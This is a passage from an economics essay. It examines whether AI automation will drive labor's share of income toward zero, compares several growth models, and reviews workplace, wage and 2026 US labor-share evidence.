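In December 2025, the economist Philip Trammell and the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel brought these arguments to a wider audience in *Capital in the 22nd Century*. They agree with Grossman that capital and labor have been complements so far, citing a review of 2,419 estimates from 77 studies. They add that growth at the technological frontier has been steady, but should have sped up if machines could already replace labor in general. However, they expect full automation to end this complementarity and capital's share of income to approach 100%.

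In *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?*, the economist Brian Albrecht points to the low estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor. These estimates are good evidence about the past, but they may not predict the effects of AI. In Korinek and Suh's simulations of the task model, the elasticity between tasks never changes, yet capital and labor become perfect substitutes once machines can do enough of the tasks.

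Another objection is that people may want some things, such as concerts, precisely because a human provides them. Trammell's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (Forethought, 2026) gives an example in which people can get at most 10 units of satisfaction from machine-made goods and at most 1 from human services. With one unit of each available, labor earns about 9% of income. Increasing machine-made goods alone to 5 units raises labor's share to 52%, and increasing them to 10 raises it to 99%, because people then have nearly all the machine-made goods they want.

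Trammell still expects the labor share to approach zero. Other things besides human work will stay scarce, such as land and natural beaches. Armies and rival companies may keep spending on machines to get ahead of each other, however many they already have. Human services also take up customers' time, which people may prefer to spend on far better entertainment from machines. He points out that arts, entertainment and recreation make up only 1.1% of US output today, and wages in that sector less than 0.6% of US output. These are reasons to doubt that a taste for human work would keep the labor share high, but they don't establish that the share would vanish. That depends on what very rich people will want, which none of the growth models can predict.

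The models compare as follows.

| Model | Is labor necessary? | Does skill respond? | Long-run labor share | Long-run growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grossman and colleagues | Yes, by assumption | Yes | Constant, at least a ÷ (a + b) | Constant, set by technical progress |
| Aghion, Jones and Jones, constant fraction automated | Yes, in ever fewer tasks | No | Positive if automation is slow enough | Constant, set by the speed of automation |
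| Acemoglu and Restrepo, new tasks | Yes, while new tasks keep pace | No | Positive, or zero if capital is cheap enough | Constant while new tasks keep pace |
| Jones and Liu, automation and better machines | Yes | No | Positive while the two balance | Constant while the two balance |
| Korinek and Suh, full automation | No | No | Zero | 18% a year in their example |
| Restrepo | Not for growth | No | Zero | Set by the growth of computing power |
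| Trammell and Patel, full automation | No | No | Zero | Rises with each improvement in technology |

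## Does AI so far resemble the technology these models assume?

In Grossman's models, machines complement labor as a whole and complement skill even more, and people respond by acquiring more skill. Economists have evidence on all these assumptions, though much of it comes from older technology.

### Are capital and labor still complements?

Most estimates of the elasticity of substitution between capital and labor are below 1. Grossman and colleagues cite a 2008 survey by Robert Chirinko, which put it between 0.4 and 0.6. They also cite work by Oberfield and Devesh Raval, who found 0.5 to 0.7 in US manufacturing. Autor and Kausik (2026), in *Resolving the automation paradox*, estimated 0.92 for the United States and 0.72 for eleven other rich countries. The best-known estimate above 1 is Karabarbounis and Neiman's 1.25.

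Grossman and colleagues' objection that this estimate ignores schooling rests on an equation for the capital share:

change in capital share = (1 − σ) × capital share × change in ln(rental price of capital) + effect of extra schooling

Here σ is the elasticity at a fixed level of schooling. Suppose it is 0.6, capital starts with 35% of income, and its rental price falls by 10%. Cheaper capital alone lowers the capital share by 1.4 percentage points. Suppose people also study more, which raises the capital share by 2.3 points. A researcher who ignores schooling would see the capital share rise by 0.9 points as capital gets cheaper, and conclude that the elasticity is about 1.26.

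The example also shows that schooling can turn a true elasticity below 1 into an estimate above 1 only if it affects the capital share more than cheaper capital does. The equation gives the direction of the bias but not its size.

Even a perfect estimate from past data might not apply to AI, because AI also changes which tasks machines can do. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) treats capital and labor as perfect substitutes within a task but sets the elasticity of substitution between tasks at 0.5.

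History also suggests that these relationships change. *Technology and Labor Markets* (Schmidt, Seegmiller and colleagues, 2025) compares the text of US patents since the mid-nineteenth century with descriptions of the tasks in each occupation. Before the 1960s, employment tended to grow in occupations whose cognitive tasks resembled new inventions, but since then it has tended to shrink in them.

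### Does AI raise the return to skill?

Schmidt and colleagues find that over the twentieth century as a whole, new technology consistently raised demand for occupations that require more education. Grossman's models require roughly this pattern. But Schmidt and colleagues predict that AI will partly reverse it and favor less educated, lower-paid occupations. Their prediction depends on the assumption that AI will mostly automate cognitive tasks that take little prior experience.

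Some workplace evidence fits that assumption. In a 2025 paper, Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond studied 5,172 customer-support agents whose employer introduced an AI assistant in stages. The assistant raised the number of problems agents solved per hour by 15% on average. Less experienced agents gained most, while the best agents got slightly faster but gave slightly worse answers. In a 2025 experiment by the research group METR, 16 experienced software developers took 19% longer on tasks where they could use AI, but their early-2025 tools are now well out of date.

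The return to schooling depends on how graduates' pay compares with the pay of people in different jobs, such as builders and care workers. A smaller gap between novices and experts in one job therefore does not necessarily mean a lower return.

In the first version of a 2025 paper, however, Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen used records from the payroll company ADP and found that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the occupations most exposed to AI had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed ones. For older workers, there was little such difference. If AI caused the decline, it replaced beginners but not experienced workers, the opposite of what one would expect if it had made novices as valuable as experts.

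In a review, the think tank Brookings called the evidence inconclusive. Sarah Eckhardt and Nathan Goldschlag used a public household survey and found that unemployment had risen less in the more exposed occupations. The survey is too small for detailed comparisons by age, so it doesn't refute the payroll result. Other researchers found that job postings in exposed occupations began to fall in 2022, before ChatGPT came out, which fits rising interest rates better than AI. All these studies compare occupations, so they have the same weakness as the comparisons of firms that Grossman and Oberfield criticized.

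Effects on pay are even harder to find. Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard linked surveys of about 25,000 Danish workers in 11 exposed occupations to official records. In 2025 they reported that AI chatbots had no significant effect on earnings or hours, and they could rule out average effects larger than about 2%. Korinek and colleagues describe the evidence on starting wages in exposed occupations as mixed. None of this evidence directly measures whether AI has raised or lowered the return to a degree.

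If AI did favor less educated workers, the stabilizing force in Grossman's models might still work for a while, in reverse. People would have reason to study less, and the equation above implies that this too would raise the capital share, because they would move into work that makes better use of machines. But Grossman and his co-authors exclude this case by assumption, and schooling cannot fall forever.

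### Can schooling keep responding?

Schooling rose by roughly 0.8 years per decade for Americans born between the 1870s and about 1950, according to Claudia Goldin and Lawrence Katz's 2008 history *The Race between Education and Technology*. The gains then slowed, and people born in 1975 had only about half a year more schooling than their parents' generation. Progress has since picked up somewhat, and the National Center for Education Statistics reports that 40% of Americans aged 25 to 29 had a bachelor's degree in 2022, up from 32% in 2010.

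In the 2021 model's illustration, capital-augmenting progress of 10% a year would require schooling to rise about eight times as fast as it did for people born before 1950.

In these models, extra skill restores capital's share, so the slowdown in schooling should have raised the labor share from the 1970s onward. The labor share fell instead, which means either that other forces were stronger or that schooling affects income shares less than the models assume.

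Skill learned at work could partly serve the same purpose as schooling. Workers in the 2021 model study part time throughout their careers. Its equations require only that learning take time away from work and make capital more useful, so it need not happen in a classroom. AI can speed up this learning. In the customer-support study, agents with two months' experience and the AI assistant did about as well as agents with more than six months' experience without it.

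But if the AI assistant supplies the knowledge, employers have less reason to pay people for having it. And if firms hire fewer beginners, fewer people will learn on the job.

### How much could change by 2030?

Daron Acemoglu's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2025) gives a prominent low estimate of AI's effect on productivity. Acemoglu multiplies the fraction of work that AI will affect by the average cost saving. He estimates that within ten years firms will profitably use AI for about 4.6% of tasks and save about 14% of the cost of each, which would raise total factor productivity by only about 0.66% over the decade. He also expects AI to widen the gap between capital income and labor income.

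Korinek, Jones and colleagues published their scenarios in September 2026 through the Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic. They use a similar calculation for productivity but add wages, investment and job search. The scenarios differ in how much work AI does, how much it saves, how often it replaces people rather than helping them, how many new tasks appear for people, and how easily people who lose their jobs find new ones. Korinek and colleagues attach no probabilities to the scenarios.

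| Result in 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work done with AI | None | 4% | 12% | 30% |
| GDP growth per year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labor share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Average wage, relative to no AI | – | +0.7% | +2.1% | +9.7% |
| Wage in cognitive jobs, relative to no AI | – | +0.4% | −0.3% | −11.5% |
| Wage in other jobs, relative to no AI | – | +1.1% | +5.9% | +33.6% |
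| Unemployment | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |

The modest scenario raises productivity by about as much as Acemoglu's estimate does, but within four years rather than ten.

In the substantial scenario, AI automates 9% of the work that people did, and new tasks replace a quarter of that, so labor's share falls by nearly 7% of its starting value. But automated tasks also become cheaper, and because tasks are complements, spending shifts toward the tasks people still do, which adds back about 2%. The economy can't build capital fast enough to keep the return on capital from rising, which takes away another 1.5%. In total, labor's share falls by about 6%, from 60% of income to roughly 56%.

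The 2% that labor gains back comes from the same kind of complementarity that makes better machines raise the labor share in Grossman's models. In this scenario, the effect of automation is more than three times as strong. However, Korinek and colleagues leave out improvements in the tasks that machines already did before 2024, which they acknowledge could be important in sustaining the labor share. Their model also doesn't let workers respond by acquiring more skill.

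The wage pattern is also the reverse of the one in Grossman's models. "Cognitive" jobs here include management, professional, sales and office work, which employ 62% of US workers. In the extreme scenario, pay for cognitive work falls while pay for manual and personal work rises by a third. This follows from the assumption that AI affects only cognitive work and that robotics does not advance rapidly. If robots improved quickly too, workers who lost office jobs would have fewer other jobs to move into.

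Unemployment rises because changing occupation is hard. In US data from 2010 to 2019, among unemployed people who found work, only about 10% of managers and professionals took a job outside cognitive occupations, compared with 28% of sales and office workers.

### Has AI already lowered the labor share?

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) put the US labor share at 52.8% in the second quarter of 2026, the lowest since the series began in 1947. That series covers businesses outside farming, which produce about 76% of GDP. The Bureau assumes that self-employed people earn the same hourly pay as employees in their sector and counts the rest of their income as capital income.

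A broader measure divides employees' pay and benefits by gross domestic income, which covers the whole economy. This share was 49.6% in the third quarter, according to International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (2026). Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 is on track to be the only year since 1929 with a share below half. The measure leaves out all self-employed people's earnings, so its level is not comparable with the Bureau's.

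Most of the decline came before generative AI. The Bureau's measure was 63.9% in early 2000 (Crosby 2026, *A new low for American workers*) and had fallen to about 56% by 2013.

AI also seems to do too little work to explain the recent fall in the labor share. Korinek and colleagues estimate that in mid-2026 AI could affect 14% of tasks and that people used it for about a tenth of the work in those tasks, or 1.4% of all work. Put into their equations, these figures imply that AI has lowered the labor share by about 0.2 percentage points under the modest scenario's assumptions and 0.8 under the extreme one's. The Bureau's figures for all businesses imply a fall of nearly 2 points in the year to the second quarter of 2026 alone.

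Rising prices account for much of that fall, because the labor share equals labor cost per unit of output divided by the price of output. In the second quarter, businesses' unit labor costs rose at an annual rate of 1.2%, while the price of their output rose at 7.4%. Profits per unit of output at nonfinancial corporations rose at an annual rate of 43%. AI may have contributed, for instance through the profits of companies that sell chips, but one would not expect prices to jump if machines were cheaply replacing workers.

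Productivity doesn't show a clear break either. Output per hour has grown by 2.1% a year since the end of 2019, faster than in the previous business cycle but equal to the average since 1947. It grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Newsroom America's *US Productivity Rises 3.6% in Third Quarter of 2026* (2026), but quarterly figures often swing by that much. Slow productivity growth doesn't completely rule out an effect from AI, because automation that saves firms little money can still shift income to capital.

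Accounting rules also affect the measured labor share. Grossman and Oberfield explain that US statisticians now count software as investment rather than as a business expense, which raises measured income and lowers labor's share of it. One study they cite reversed this change and found a labor share that was low but within the range of the last century. How software is counted matters more as firms spend more on AI software. Some pay in company stock also shows up as capital income, so the figures may understate what AI engineers earn.

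### Can wages rise while labor's share falls?

The average wage equals the labor share times output per hour. If output per hour rises by 10% while the labor share falls from 60% to 57%, the wage rises by 4.5%. In all of Korinek and colleagues' scenarios, the average wage rises even though the labor share falls.

Autor and Kausik go further and argue that the fall in the labor share can itself raise wages. Automation lets an economy make better use of its capital, so output rises, but workers get a smaller fraction of it. For a given amount of capital per hour worked, a particular labor share maximizes the wage. Autor and Kausik estimate that the actual share is above that level in all twelve countries they studied. They find that cutting the US labor share by 1% of its value raises the average wage by 2.4%. By their calculation, the falling share accounted for about 16% of US real wage growth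 from 1954 to 2019.

These numbers are doubtful, because they depend on the units used for capital. In the Cobb-Douglas case, which is close to Autor and Kausik's US estimate, their method implies that a 1% cut in the labor share raises the wage by this percentage:

labor share × ln(capital per hour worked) − 1

With a labor share of 0.6 and $200 of capital per hour, the formula gives a 2.2% rise in the wage. If we count capital in thousands of dollars, the same $200 becomes 0.2, and the formula gives a 2% fall. But the choice of units cannot change what automation does to wages. Productivity can still grow enough to outweigh a falling labor share, since that point doesn't depend on this estimate.

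Autor and Kausik also assume competitive markets. If the labor share falls because of firms' market power, they expect wages to fall with it. In the year to the second quarter of 2026, output per hour in US nonfarm business rose by 2.2%, but hourly pay adjusted for consumer prices fell by 0.1%.
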